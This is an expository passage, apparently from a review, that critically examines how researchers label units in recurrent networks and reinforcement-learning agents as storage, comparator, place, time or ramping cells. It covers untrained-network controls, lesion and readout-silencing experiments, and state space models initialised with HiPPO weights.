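For w = 8, the boundaries are b = −5.07 and b = −2.93, and the unit can hold either of two values when b is between them. For w below 4, the square root has no real value, so no bias gives the unit two stable states.

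In a larger network, steady input from other units has the same effect as a change in b. The unit with w = 8 and b = −4 would keep its memory under a constant extra input of 1, but an extra input of 1.1 would eventually leave it with only one state. The unit can keep its memory under larger inputs if they are brief. If it is at 0.98, an input of −3 lasting one step lowers it to 0.70, and it then climbs back. If the input lasts two steps, the unit drops to 0.19, which is below the threshold, and continues down to 0.02.

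A single unit can also drift slowly, as Zipser's network does. When w is exactly 4, the slope at 0.5 is 1 and deviations from 0.5 fade very slowly. A unit that starts at 0.6 is still at 0.59 after ten steps and 0.57 after fifty. McAuley and colleagues found signs that their nine-unit network had settled close to a similar boundary between one resting state and two, since adding 0.01 to each unit's activity at every step gave it a second resting state.

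### The effect of noise

Zipser had noticed that random noise in the units could, surprisingly, slow the loss of a stored value. A single unit is enough to show why. In one case that McAuley and Stampfli worked through, w = 6 and b = −3. If the stored value is 0.6, the next value without noise is 0.646, a step toward the upper fixed point. If noise first pushes the unit to 0.75 or 0.45 with equal probability, the next value is 0.818 or 0.426, which average 0.622. Because the curve flattens toward the top, the upward push raises the next value by less than the downward push lowers it, so on average the unit stays closer to 0.6. With w = 3.8 there is a single attractor at 0.5, and noise speeds up the loss instead.

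However, averages make the noisy unit look better than it is. On the trials where it landed at 0.426, it was already below the threshold and, without another push, would end near zero. McAuley and colleagues ran a better test, in which their network had to judge on each trial whether two intensities were the same. At short delays, the network needed a difference of about 0.04 to be right 71% of the time without noise, and about 0.10 with the largest amount of noise. But the noisy network got little worse as the delay grew, and at long delays it did better than the noise-free one.

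### Units that other units keep active

Now add a second unit, y, with no connection to itself. It receives its input from the storage unit x, with w = 8 and b = −4 for both:

y(t+1) = σ(8x(t) − 4)

Like the copying unit in the first section, y gets the same labels as the unit that drives it, x. Testing how well each unit recovers from a disturbance would wrongly pick y, which holds no memory, over x, which does. If a researcher sets y to zero for one step, x restores it to 0.98 on the next. If the researcher sets x to zero for one step, x stays near zero for the rest of the delay and causes y to fall too.

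A more useful test is to give the unit the same input from the rest of the network on both kinds of trial. The storage unit keeps its two values because its own feedback separates them, while the driven unit loses the difference in one step.

Even this test can miss storage that is shared between units. Suppose two units have no self-connections and each excites the other with strength 8. If both are at 0.98 or both are at 0.02, they stay there, so the pair stores one bit. Neither unit stores anything by itself, and holding either unit's input constant would make that unit look like a driven unit. In a case like this, "storage unit" can only mean a member of the loop.

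### The division of labour in the 1998 model

Moody, Wise and colleagues (1998), in *A model that accounts for activity in primate frontal cortex*, trained a fully recurrent network on a spatial version of delayed match-to-sample. After a stimulus appears at one location, the network has to report a match when a later stimulus appears in the same place and ignore stimuli anywhere else. This is harder than a task with a single test because the network would fail if it stored only the latest stimulus. It has to remember the first location while other stimuli appear in between.

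The network developed two separate groups of units, although the training did not require this. "Storage" units formed a system with one stable fixed point for each sample location. Each sample moved the system to the corresponding fixed point, where it could stay until the match. "Comparator" units received input from both the storage units and the current stimulus. The combined input produced different patterns of activity depending on whether the two agreed, and these patterns determined the output.

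A comparator can work like the gate unit described earlier, with a storage unit in place of the cue. Suppose the storage unit is near 1 when the sample was on the left, and the stimulus input is 1 when a stimulus is on the left now. The comparator's activity is then 0.88 if both are true, 0.12 if only one is, and 0.002 if neither is. During the delay there is no stimulus, so its activity is 0.12 after a left sample and 0.002 after any other. This gives it a discrimination index of 0.96, higher than that of most storage units, although it cannot hold the location if the storage unit stops driving it.

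Moody and colleagues found that both types of unit were tuned to direction, so direction tuning alone would not have separated them. Their analysis of the dynamics showed which units formed a system that could rest in a different state for each location, and which units depended on that system. The system had exactly one of these resting states, or fixed points, for each location, which is the number the task requires.

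### Why the labels fitted this network

The labels matched the mechanism here largely because they were defined in terms of it. "Storage" referred to a system with the right fixed points, which is a much stronger claim than "active in the delay". The task also made the fixed points easier to find, because a limited set of locations gives a limited set of states, unlike the graded quantity in Zipser's task.

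The division between storage and comparator units also depended on network size. When Moody and colleagues gave their networks plenty of hidden units, the networks still stored and compared, but both functions were spread out and individual units took part in both. Perhaps a small network has to use each unit efficiently, while a large one can spread the work in many equally good ways and nothing favors one that keeps the functions separate. If so, the clear division in small networks is a poor guide to how large networks and brains are organized.

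Later models support the same conclusion. In *Acquisition and performance of delayed-response* (2005), Gisiger, Kerszberg and Changeux damaged cells in a network that had learned match-to-sample. Its performance declined gradually as the damage increased, as one would expect if no single cell is essential. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) found the storage components of trained RNNs only after a change of basis, describing the state by weighted combinations of units instead of by single units. In the simplest case, the sum of two units' activities might hold one item and their difference another. Each unit would then be selective for both items, and neither unit alone would store either one.

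The idea of comparator units has held up somewhat better. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (2021) trained networks with several modules on a task also given to monkeys, which was to judge whether a sample and a test stimulus belonged to the same category. In one module, meant to correspond to the prefrontal cortex, units combined the remembered and current stimuli nonlinearly, as comparators must. The study found that this integration contributed causally to the network's decisions.

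### What the resemblance to monkey neurons left open

Moody and colleagues compared their units with single neurons from the premotor and prefrontal cortex. Many neurons in both regions behaved like storage units. Others behaved like comparators, and some seemed to do both, as units did in the larger networks. No neuron had the same properties as the model's output unit, although four prefrontal neurons and one premotor neuron resembled it more closely than any of the hidden units did.

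This is decent evidence that the brain contains the kinds of signal that the model uses, but much weaker evidence that it produces them in the same way. A neuron "behaves like a storage unit" if its firing has the right pattern, but a driven unit such as y has that pattern too. In the model, we can tell the two apart from the weights and fixed points, but in the monkey only the firing was available. That firing might also reflect attention to the place where the match will appear, as much of the delay firing did in Lebedev and colleagues' experiment.

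Two networks can also produce similar activity by different means. *Computing by Robust Transience* (2017) describes networks trained on the category-matching task whose units closely resembled neurons in the monkeys' parietal and prefrontal cortex. Those networks relied mainly on reliable paths between stable and slowly changing states, so a similar resemblance to neurons supported a rather different account. Rival models with largely random connections have also fitted recordings from memory tasks.

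A mismatch between a model's activity and a monkey's does not rule out the model's mechanism either. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and Williams found that the geometry of the activity varied greatly between types of RNN trained on the same task, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same. How closely a model's activity resembles a monkey's therefore depends partly on which type of network the modeller chose.

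## Selective units in networks with random connections

A network with random connections that has learned nothing can contain many units that pass the usual tests for selectivity. So learning may not explain the selective units in Zipser's network or the 1998 network of Moody and colleagues, which had both learned their tasks before anyone labelled their units.

### A random network that distinguishes two frequencies

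In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) built a randomly connected network to explain recordings from mice. The mice saw or heard an irregular train of pulses and judged whether its average rate was above or below a learned threshold. Najafi and colleagues (2020) had found both excitatory and inhibitory cells in the posterior parietal cortex whose firing depended on the choice. Sederberg and Nemenman tested whether a network would produce the same data without a separate pool of cells for each choice. Such pools, with specific wiring within and between them, are the obvious explanation for the recordings.

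Their network had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units. Each unit had a 20% chance of connecting to any other. Connection strengths were also random, but inhibitory connections were on average four times as strong as excitatory ones, to make up for the smaller number of inhibitory units. Training did not change these connections.

On each trial, the network received either 8 or 16 pulses at random times within one second, always through the same 80 excitatory units. Twice as many pulses would normally make the whole network more active, and almost any unit would then seem selective for the 16-pulse train. Sederberg and Nemenman therefore made the pulses in the 8-pulse train about 2.1 times as large, which kept the network's average activity equal at the two frequencies.

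Each unit was scored with the AUC and a shuffle test. Across 14 random networks, an average of 36% of excitatory units and 35% of inhibitory units were significantly selective, and the share in individual networks ranged from 14% to 82%. Only 5% of untuned units would pass this test.

Most of the preferences were weak. The average of 2|AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for no preference and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.08. For a unit that prefers the faster train, that means an AUC of 0.54, barely enough for significance with 400 trials at each frequency. The average in the mice was higher, between 0.10 and 0.16.

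Weakly selective units together can still be informative. A single unit with an AUC of 0.54 would identify the frequency on about 53% of trials, but an ideal readout of 420 such units would reach about 93% if their noise were independent. Sederberg and Nemenman trained a linear classifier on the 420 units that received no pulses directly. It was right on 69% to 86% of trials, depending on the network, compared with about 70% to 85% for the mouse recordings.

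The random network even reproduced some of the evidence for separate pools. Units with the same preference had more strongly correlated activity than units with opposite preferences. Inhibitory units connected to 24% of the excitatory units with the opposite preference, but only 18% of those with the same preference. This difference arose without design, because random wiring always contains chance imbalances that help determine which frequency each unit prefers. Sorting the units by preference therefore reveals the imbalances.

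The discrimination task had no delay. The classifier read the network's activity while the pulses were still arriving, and the network never had to keep anything in memory after they stopped. The slower train also had larger pulses, so the first pulse was enough to tell the trains apart, as Sederberg and Nemenman acknowledge. Some units may therefore have been selective for pulse size rather than frequency.

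### How random connections create preferences

A simplified example shows how two units can acquire opposite preferences by chance. Each unit in the network turns its total input x into activity through an S-shaped curve:

g(x) = ½(1 + tanh(x − 2))

Suppose the slow train of large pulses gives a unit an input of 2 half of the time and 0 the other half, while the fast train of small pulses gives it a steady input of 1. The average input is the same, but the average activity is 0.26 for the slow train and 0.12 for the fast one. If another unit's incoming connections happen to be three times as strong, its input is 6 half of the time for the slow train and a steady 3 for the fast one. Its activity can't exceed 1, so much of the input from the large pulses has no effect, and the average activity is 0.51 for the slow train and 0.88 for the fast one.

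In the full network, the units also drive one another, which amplifies some patterns of activity more than others. Near the network's resting state, its activity is approximately a sum of patterns called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue λ = a + iω, and after a brief input the pattern changes over time as

exp((a − 1)t) × exp(iωt)

where t is in units of 20 milliseconds, the time constant of a single unit. A pattern with a larger a fades more slowly, so the effects of successive pulses build up in it. If ω is not zero, the pattern also oscillates, and the timing of the pulses affects how well they reinforce one another. Each pattern involves some units more than others, so a difference between the trains that affects one pattern shows up as a preference in particular units.

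Sederberg and Nemenman checked this account by correlating the eigenvectors with the units' AUCs. Eigenvectors with a larger value of a were more likely to match the arrangement of preferences across the network. The correlation for the best-matching eigenvector averaged 0.52 across six networks, so even the best match explained only about a quarter of the variation. The eigenvectors are evidently part of the explanation, but they don't yet predict which units will prefer which frequency.

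The same formula suggests this network would have a very short memory. Its largest eigenvalues were about 0.17 in size, so near the resting state the slowest pattern would fade with a time constant of no more than 24 milliseconds. Hardly any trace of the frequency would remain after a one-second delay, unless the pulses had pushed the network far from its resting state.

If units' preferences come from how a particular input interacts with random wiring, they should change when the input changes. Sederberg and Nemenman tested this by switching the input frequencies from 8 and 16 pulses per second to 10 and 20. On average, 22% of units gained or lost significant selectivity (range 8% to 42% across networks). They predict that neurons in the parietal cortex will also gain or lose selectivity if an experimenter moves the boundary between "slow" and "fast", whereas neurons in dedicated pools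 would keep their preferences. The 22% is probably an overestimate, since many units were close to the threshold for significance and some would have crossed it in a second run at the original frequencies. An experiment in mice would need such a repeat run as a baseline.

### Three models of a task with a delay

*From Fixed Points to Chaos* (Barak, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) compared random and organised networks on a task that requires memory. Monkeys felt a vibration, waited three seconds, felt a second vibration and reported which had the higher frequency. Some neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex stayed tuned to the first frequency throughout the delay, but the tuning of most neurons changed considerably over time.

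The most organised of the three models was a line attractor designed to store the frequency. Machens, Romo and Brody (2005), in *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition*, had already shown that a simple designed network could take in the first frequency, hold it and compare it with the second. The least organised was a reservoir, a network with fixed random connections in which only the readout learns. Its activity was chaotic, meaning that small differences between states grow over time. The third model also started with random connections, but training adjusted both its recurrent connections and its readout.

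Counting tuned units is a poor way to choose between these models. If a linear readout can recover the first frequency from a network, at least some of the units must vary with that frequency, so all three models will contain tuned units. A better measure is how long each unit keeps its tuning. At each moment, a researcher can describe a unit's activity r as a straight-line function of the first frequency f₁:

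r(t) = a₀(t) + a₁(t) f₁

A positive a₁ means that the unit is more active after higher frequencies, and a negative a₁ means the reverse. In an ideal line attractor, the state stops moving once the network has stored the frequency, so each unit keeps the same a₁ for the rest of the delay. In the chaotic network the state keeps moving, so a unit may lose its tuning or reverse it. A unit with a₁ = 1 in the first half of the delay and −1 in the second half is strongly tuned throughout, but averaging its activity over the whole delay makes it look untuned.

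To compare whole populations, the researcher correlates the units' a₁ values at one time with their values at another. Barak (2016), in *Mixed selectivity and reservoir computing*, presents these correlations for the designed network, the trained network and the recorded neurons, comparing the end of the delay with the stimulus period and with the middle of the delay. A high correlation means the population represents the frequency in the same way at both times. Even when the correlation is low, a readout suited to the later time may recover the frequency.

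The random network was surprisingly good at the task and at matching some features of the recordings. The partly trained network matched the recordings better, but none of the three models reproduced every feature. Barak and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may start out random with respect to a new task and rely at first on changes in the readout, then develop more stable tuning with further training. That is plausible, but recordings from trained monkeys can't show what their networks were like before training.

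*Delay activity dynamics* (2018) added two population measures and applied them to recordings from four monkey experiments. The first was how precisely the time since the start of the delay could be decoded from the activity. Time can't be decoded this way in a simple attractor, because the state soon stops changing. The second was the number of dimensions that the population's path covered as the delay went on. This number grows in a random reservoir, because the activity keeps moving in new directions. In the recordings, time was often decodable, but the paths always stayed low-dimensional. Neither simple attractors nor random reservoirs fit both findings, but RNNs trained by backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors) did. This is stronger evidence against the purely random account than the 2013 comparison provided.

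### Place cells in vision networks

The same question arises for labels in navigation research. A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular location, a head-direction cell when it faces a particular way, and a border cell when it is near a wall. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for all three in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. These networks aren't recurrent and have no memory, so any spatial tuning must come from the current image.

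Luo and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a virtual laboratory, where it took 24 views in different directions at each of 289 locations. They passed each view through a vision network and classified the network's units using criteria adapted from neuroscience for three types of cell. A unit counted as a border cell, for example, if its activity near one of the walls differed enough from its activity in the centre. Many units met the criteria for at least one type, and most of these met the criteria for more than one. Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random weights.

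In both trained and untrained networks, a linear decoder could also recover the agent's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall, performing much better than chance on locations it had not seen. Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how place-like, direction-like or border-like they were, removed the top-ranked ones and trained a new decoder on the rest. Removing a large share of these units raised the error very little, about as much as removing the same number at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder raised the error more, though decoding still worked to some extent.

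Luo and colleagues retrained the decoder after each removal, so this result shows only what information the remaining units contain. The original decoder may still have used the place-like units. Silencing those units only in the readout, without retraining the decoder, would test this directly.

The reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* liked the warning but thought the conclusions went too far. One noted that the walls of the virtual room had distinctive visual features, which might make location unusually easy to read from an image, and that real place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark. Another objected that most tuned units in the networks depended on both location and direction, whereas many cells in the hippocampus have no strong preference for direction. This reviewer also argued that decoding location is not the same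 as navigating, and that Luo and colleagues had ignored experiments in which manipulating place cells changed an animal's behaviour. To show that the cells are superfluous, they would need to lesion the tuned units in a network that navigates.

In their reply, Luo and colleagues said that they intended the vision networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the hippocampus. The networks were meant to show what researchers would find by applying the standard criteria to a system with no spatial purpose. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision and to test other environments. They also rejected a reviewer's suggestion that training a decoder on location had turned the vision networks into navigation systems, since linear readouts are standard in neuroscience and location could also be decoded from untrained networks. They are right about this, because training the decoder never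 altered the networks' units. But the reviewers are right that a null hypothesis has to match the brain data quantitatively before it can explain them away. The experiments make a good case for using vision networks as a control, but they only weakly support the claim that place cells are superfluous.

### The untrained-network control

For an RNN, the control is to run the same labelling procedure on the untrained network, using random starting weights saved before training. The untrained and trained networks get the same trials, with the same noise, time windows and thresholds. Several sets of starting weights are necessary, because the share of selective units in Sederberg and Nemenman's networks ranged from 14% to 82%. If 40% of a trained network's units were selective for a stimulus while it was on, that could look like a large increase or a large decrease, depending on which random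 network it was compared with.

A random network is less likely to show selectivity during the delay than during the sample, and whether it does depends on the strength of its starting weights. Suppose a random network multiplies the difference between the A and B states by 0.9 at every step. After a 50-step delay, only 0.5% of the difference remains. If the factor is 0.99, 61% remains. Choosing weak starting weights can therefore make training look responsible for all of the delay selectivity. One safeguard is to add a second control that shuffles the trained network's recurrent weights, which keeps their strengths but destroys their arrangement.

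The control should also compare the size of the differences, because in a noise-free network even the remaining 0.5% would make a unit count as selective. Tracking individual units through training also helps, because a unit with the same preference before and after training probably got it from its initial connections.

If the trained and untrained networks have similar numbers of labelled units, with similarly strong tuning, the label is not evidence that training created a specialised group. If the trained network has many more, training probably affected selectivity, but the network may not use the additional selective units. The same control is needed for time cells, which are also common in untrained agents.

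### When a readout uses random selectivity

A reservoir's units get their tuning by chance, but a trained readout can still use them to solve a task, as in the random model of Barak and colleagues. Some of the labelled units in such a network contribute to the answer even though training never changed them. Finding equally many labelled units in an untrained network therefore can't show that those units are useless.

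The readout doesn't necessarily rely on the units with the best labels. Suppose unit x has an activity of +0.1 after A and −0.1 after B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Unit y carries the same noise and nothing else. A readout of x alone is right on 84% of trials, but x − y cancels the noise and is always right. Unit y therefore gets as large a readout weight as x, although its AUC is 0.5 and no selectivity test would label it. Something similar could happen in Sederberg and Nemenman's network, where all the noise comes from the timing of the pulses and so affects many units together. Shared noise may also help explain why the decoder weights in Luo and colleagues' experiment identified more important units than the tuning scores did.

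Readout-only silencing can show whether a trained readout depends more on the labelled units than on the same number of random units. In the two-unit example, hiding x reduces accuracy to 50% and hiding y reduces it to 84%.

In a memory task, if the difference between the A and B states disappears during the delay, training the readout can't restore it. Training the readout also doesn't change how the network preserves the difference, unless the output feeds back into the hidden units. Two readouts trained on the same reservoir could therefore depend on different units, even though the same recurrent connections carry the sample through the delay.

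## Time cells in reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have recorded time cells in the hippocampus, the striatum and other parts of the brain, and some think animals use these cells to measure time or to remember what happened when. It is very hard to switch off only the time cells in an animal, so Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in artificial agents, using the same labels as the animal studies.

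### The agents and their tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions rather than from being given the right answers. At each time step, Lin and colleagues' agents passed their input through 128 LSTM units and another layer to produce two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives the probability of each possible action. The value predicts future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Only the policy determines what the agent does, and the value is used only during training, to help adjust the weights.

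In the duration-comparison task, the agent received two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps and separated by a 20-step delay, and had to report which had lasted longer. In the delayed non-match task, a stimulus appeared on the left or right, 40 empty steps followed, and then both stimuli appeared. The agent had to choose the one it had not seen before the delay. This task requires memory but not timing, but as in delayed response, activity during the delay could be a plan for the choice rather than a memory of the stimulus.

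Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on each task from different random weights, and accuracy was close to 100% on both tasks. Time cells were about equally common in the two groups. Ramping cells were more common in the agents trained on duration comparison, so more units in that group were labeled as both time cells and ramping cells.

### Time cells before training

In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none qualified as a ramping cell. The task made no difference.

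The likely reason is that an untrained network's activity decays toward a resting state during an empty delay. Suppose a unit loses half of its activity at every step, as the cell state of an LSTM unit roughly does when the starting weights are small. After 20 steps, less than a millionth of the activity remains. But in a network without noise, the decay is the same on every trial, so the unit still counts as a time cell. It doesn't count as a ramping cell, because the correlation between its activity and time over 40 steps is only −0.46, far short of the threshold.

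The time-cell label is no evidence that a network has learned anything about time. Ramping cells are more interesting, since they appeared only with training and were more common when the task required timing. However, the non-match agents developed fewer ramping cells when Lin and colleagues stopped resetting the units to zero between trials.

### Separate units for value and policy

Lin and colleagues suspected that the agent develops ramping cells because of its value output, even though it only has to remember "left" or "right". They used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of waiting reduces the value of a reward by 1%. If the agent can expect a reward of 1 at the end of the 40-step delay, the correct value is 0.67 when the delay begins and climbs to 1 in almost a straight line. A network needs some record of elapsed time to produce this output, and ramping units are a simple way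 to provide it.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by building agents with two separate LSTM layers of 128 units, one for the value and one for the policy. Many of these agents failed to learn the non-match task, so the results come only from those that succeeded. Time cells and ramping cells were both common in the value layer. The policy layer had almost no ramping cells, and its units oscillated during the delay. Some of the oscillating units still passed the test for time cells, although their tuning curves looked nothing like those of time cells in the original agents.

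Lin and colleagues conclude that learning to estimate value produces both ramping cells and time cells. The evidence is good for ramping cells, but the conclusion is too strong for time cells, which are also abundant in networks that have not learned to estimate anything. Value learning may explain why the time cells of trained agents have a single peak, but a unit can be classified as a time cell without one.

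The two layers also differed in whether their units responded differently to left and right samples. For each unit, Lin and colleagues correlated the tuning curve from left trials with the one from right trials. The correlation was very close to 1 for almost all units in the value layer and negative for most units in the policy layer. The value layer's result makes sense because an agent that nearly always answers correctly can expect the same reward after either sample, so estimating value doesn't require distinguishing them.

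A correlation near 1 doesn't prove that a unit carries no information about the sample, because correlation measures how similar two curves are in shape, not in height. Unit 4 in the earlier four-unit example was twice as active after A as after B throughout the delay, yet its two curves have a correlation of 1. Lin and colleagues' example units from the value layer looked the same on both kinds of trial, so the conclusion is probably right, but a decoder would have been a better test.

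In these agents, the value layer has no connection to the actions, so deleting the whole layer after training could not change any choice. Its time cells and ramping cells therefore contribute nothing to the agent's answers, even though they meet every criterion from the animal studies. This argument doesn't apply to the original agents, in which both outputs depend on the same 128 units.

### A version with nothing to remember

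Lin and colleagues also trained agents on a control task with the same stimuli and delay, in which "left" was always the right choice. These agents learned much faster. Their units still peaked one after another through the delay, although there was nothing to remember.

A decoder could recover the sample from the units at every step of the delay in the memory task, but its accuracy fell gradually to chance in the control task, where agents did not have to remember the sample. The units' tuning curves for left and right trials were nearly identical in the control task, whereas most units in the memory task had negatively correlated curves.

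This comparison is well designed because the architecture and stimuli are the same and only the reward rule differs. It supports the conclusion that a network preserves the sample because it needs to remember it, and that a sequence of time cells can occur with or without a memory. Salz and colleagues (2016) reported something similar in rats, whose time cells also formed sequences on a looping track with no memory load. The comparison does not show which units preserve the sample in the agents that remember it.

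The control agents also kept performing well when Lin and colleagues lesioned their units. This is expected, since an agent needs its recurrent layer very little to always choose "left", but it means that a network can contain a complete sequence of time cells and hardly depend on it. Unlike the lesion results for the main tasks, this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing labelled units with random ones.

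In a third version of the task, the agent could move around a triangular arena during the delay. This made the time-cell label ambiguous in another way, because an agent that takes a similar path on every trial will be in a similar place at a given moment. The information carried by the units dropped significantly when Lin and colleagues scrambled the agent's location in the analysis, but scrambling the time or the sample made no significant difference. Some "time cells" in this version may therefore have been tuned to place.

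The missing effect of the sample is puzzling, since the agent had to remember the sample. The agent may have waited in a different part of the arena after each sample. Its input included its position, so it could have used where it stood to remember the sample.

### Accurate timing on wrong answers

Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) studied four agents with 512 LSTM units each in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*. A decoder identified how long a stimulus had been on with 99.56% accuracy, and it did just as well in the delay between the stimuli, when the agent did not need to keep time. A decoder trained only on trials with correct answers was about equally accurate on trials with wrong ones, although one might expect the time cells' timing to be off on those trials if the agent used them to judge durations. The 2023 study found the same in its 50 duration-comparison agents.

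Huang and colleagues conclude that encoding time is separate from judging duration. That is possible, but the agent also has to remember the first duration for 20 steps and compare it with the second. If its mistakes arise in remembering or comparing, the agent could answer wrongly even if it depends completely on its time cells and they encode time perfectly. A more direct test would be to replace the state at step 20 of a stimulus with the state from step 25 and see whether the agent then judges the stimulus to be longer.

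### The two knock-out experiments

In the first experiment, Lin and colleagues lesioned time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units for the whole trial. Accuracy fell as they lesioned more units and eventually approached chance. All three kinds of lesion reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both the duration comparison and delayed non-match tasks.

The second experiment used readout-only silencing. Silencing each of the three groups again did about equal harm, but many more units had to be silenced before accuracy dropped.

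The most reliable result is the difference between the two experiments. They apply different procedures to the same kinds of units, so the difference doesn't depend on what the labels mean. It shows that the output layers can do without many of the units as long as the rest behave normally. Most of the harm from a lesion must therefore come from its effect on the remaining units, and the reasons can be calculated in a simpler, linear network.

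Neither experiment shows which units hold the memory. The lesions lasted through the sample, the delay and the choice, so a lesioned network might have failed to store the sample, rather than to hold it or use it. Only a lesion timed to part of the trial could separate these failures. Readout-only silencing affects the answer only at the step when the agent chooses. If a unit helps carry the sample early in the delay but is quiet by the choice, hiding it from the readout will not impair performance.

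The comparison between groups supports the narrower claim that removing time cells is, on average, no more harmful than removing units from the whole network. Lin and colleagues infer from this that time cells and ramping cells have no special role. Whether that follows depends on how many units are labeled as time cells or ramping cells.

### When nearly every unit has the label

A random set of units drawn from the whole network will include some labelled as time cells. If most units in the network are time cells, most of the random set will be too, and the experiment will mostly compare one set of time cells with another.

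A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of units that have the label. Suppose that removing a labelled unit lowers accuracy by a and removing an unlabelled one lowers it by b, and that these effects add up, which is roughly true at best and only for small lesions. Removing k labelled units costs ka. Removing k random units costs k(pa + (1 − p)b) on average. The difference is

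k(1 − p)(a − b)

The experiment therefore shows only a fraction 1 − p of the true difference between labelled and unlabelled units, where p is the fraction of units that are time cells. If 90% of the units are time cells, it shows only a tenth of the difference.

Lin and colleagues give the time-cell counts for each task only in a bar chart. The nearest figures in their text come from a different test, which asked whether a unit carried significant information about the combination of stimulus and time. In duration comparison, 5,889 of the 6,400 units in the 50 agents passed, and in delayed non-match 5,888 did, or 92% in both cases. The share of time cells could be lower, because a unit could also pass this test by carrying information about the stimulus, and the threshold was looser than for the time-cell label. Lin and colleagues do say that the share of time cells was much higher than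 in animals.

Even if all of the agent's performance depended on time cells, lesioning time cells and lesioning random units could produce curves that look the same. Suppose 92% of the units really were time cells and the rest did nothing. If lesioning 20 time cells lowered accuracy from 100% to 80%, lesioning 20 random units would lower it to about 81.6%, because 18 or 19 of them would be time cells. Each measurement of accuracy used 100 trials, which alone gives an error of about 4 percentage points. Averaging over 50 selections in each of 50 agents could still reveal a gap of 1.6 points, but the gap would be hard to see in Lin and colleagues' plot, which shows averages surrounded by bands of one standard deviation.

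Large lesions can't help distinguish the groups, because the groups overlap more as they grow. Any two sets of 125 units from a network of 128 share at least 122. Lin and colleagues also had to add other units to a group once it ran out of labelled ones. If an agent had 30 ramping cells, for example, half of a 60-unit "ramping" lesion would be other cells.

Comparing lesions of ramping cells with lesions of random cells is more informative in the non-match task, where ramping cells were less common and a random set would contain fewer of them. In that task, small lesions of either kind did equal harm, which is decent evidence that ramping cells matter no more than other cells. For time cells, the equal harm is weak evidence either way.

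Better controls exist for a label this common. One is to draw the comparison units only from those without the label, though a network with ten unlabelled units allows only small lesions. Another is to rank all units by temporal information and compare the top 30 with the bottom 30, which works even if every unit passes the test. Matching the groups for activity would also help, since removing a very active unit disturbs a network more, whatever its tuning.

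Still, if almost every unit is a time cell, singling out the time cells as the part of the network that keeps time makes little sense. The untrained networks and the control task already show that the label is a poor guide to what a unit does, even if the lesion experiment does not show that tuning is irrelevant.

### Time cells from the starting weights

Lu and colleagues could make the time cells in their state space model disappear without lesioning anything. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on a harder version of duration comparison, in which the agent had to pick the longest of three stimuli, and it chose correctly 86.5% of the time. They labelled its units with nearly the same criteria that Lin and colleagues used.

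In the first version of *State Space Models Naturally Produce Traveling Waves, Time Cells*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the time cells to "learned rotational dynamics". In the revised version, they report that the sequence exists before training. It comes from HiPPO, a mathematical method for choosing the starting weights so that the units together form a compressed record of past input. HiPPO gives the units a wide range of rotation speeds, so they peak at different times.

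Lu and colleagues then tried other starting weights. To measure the sequence, they counted the steps, out of 30 in the delay, at which at least one active unit peaked.

| Starting weights | Steps with a peak, before training | Steps with a peak, after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 13.7 | 13.5 | 88.1% |
| A formula that approximates HiPPO | 13.5 | 13.1 | 88.7% |
| Evenly spaced rotation speeds | 21.0 | 8.5 | 65.6% |
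| Decay without rotation | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.8% |
| Random | 2.1 | 2.6 | 86.9% |

The last two networks had almost no sequence of time cells but were about as accurate as the ones with HiPPO weights. The network with the fullest sequence before training was the least accurate, although its results varied a lot between runs. A sequence of time cells is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. But a network with different starting weights may learn a different solution, so the experiment can't rule out that a network with time cells uses them.

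These results may seem to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that untrained networks contain many time cells, probably because the two groups measured different things. If every unit's activity simply decays after the stimulus, all the units peak at the first step. Lu and colleagues would then count only one step with a peak, even though each unit could still pass the shuffle test for a time cell.

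The HiPPO weights did help when conditions changed. Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay from 30 steps to 100 without further training, and accuracy fell to about 74% with both HiPPO and random starting weights. After they retrained only the readout, accuracy rose to 88.0% in the HiPPO network and 78.5% in the random one. In another test, they froze the internal weights at their starting values and trained only the readout. The HiPPO network reached 72.5% and the random one 53.1%, where chance was 33.3%. The rotating units evidently provide a record of elapsed time that a new readout can use, even if the original task can be solved without one.

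Lu and colleagues also lesioned units, but chose them by position in the network instead of by label. In a HiPPO network, low-numbered units rotate quickly and high-numbered ones rotate slowly. Removing about 20 units had little effect when they started with the fast ones, but accuracy fell immediately when they started with the slow ones. Although time cells and ramping cells are among the slow units, the experiment doesn't show that these labels matter, because it compares slow units with fast ones. To show that they do, it would need to compare slow units with and without a label.

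Lesioning any single unit had no significant effect. The two largest drops came from units 35 and 40, neither of which belonged to the visible sequence of time cells. These lesions are easier to interpret than those in an LSTM because each unit in this model updates its own state without input from the others. Setting one unit to zero leaves the rest unchanged, so lesioning a unit is the same as silencing it only at the readout. The weak effects therefore suggest that the readout draws on many units, as it did in Lin and colleagues' agents.

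### Units that oscillate with the answer

Another way to choose units is to start from the output. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), an agent watched a video and had to mark a fixed interval repeatedly, for example by selecting the action "Interval" on every fourth frame. The agent had separate action and value networks, and the analysis covers the 256 LSTM units of the action network.

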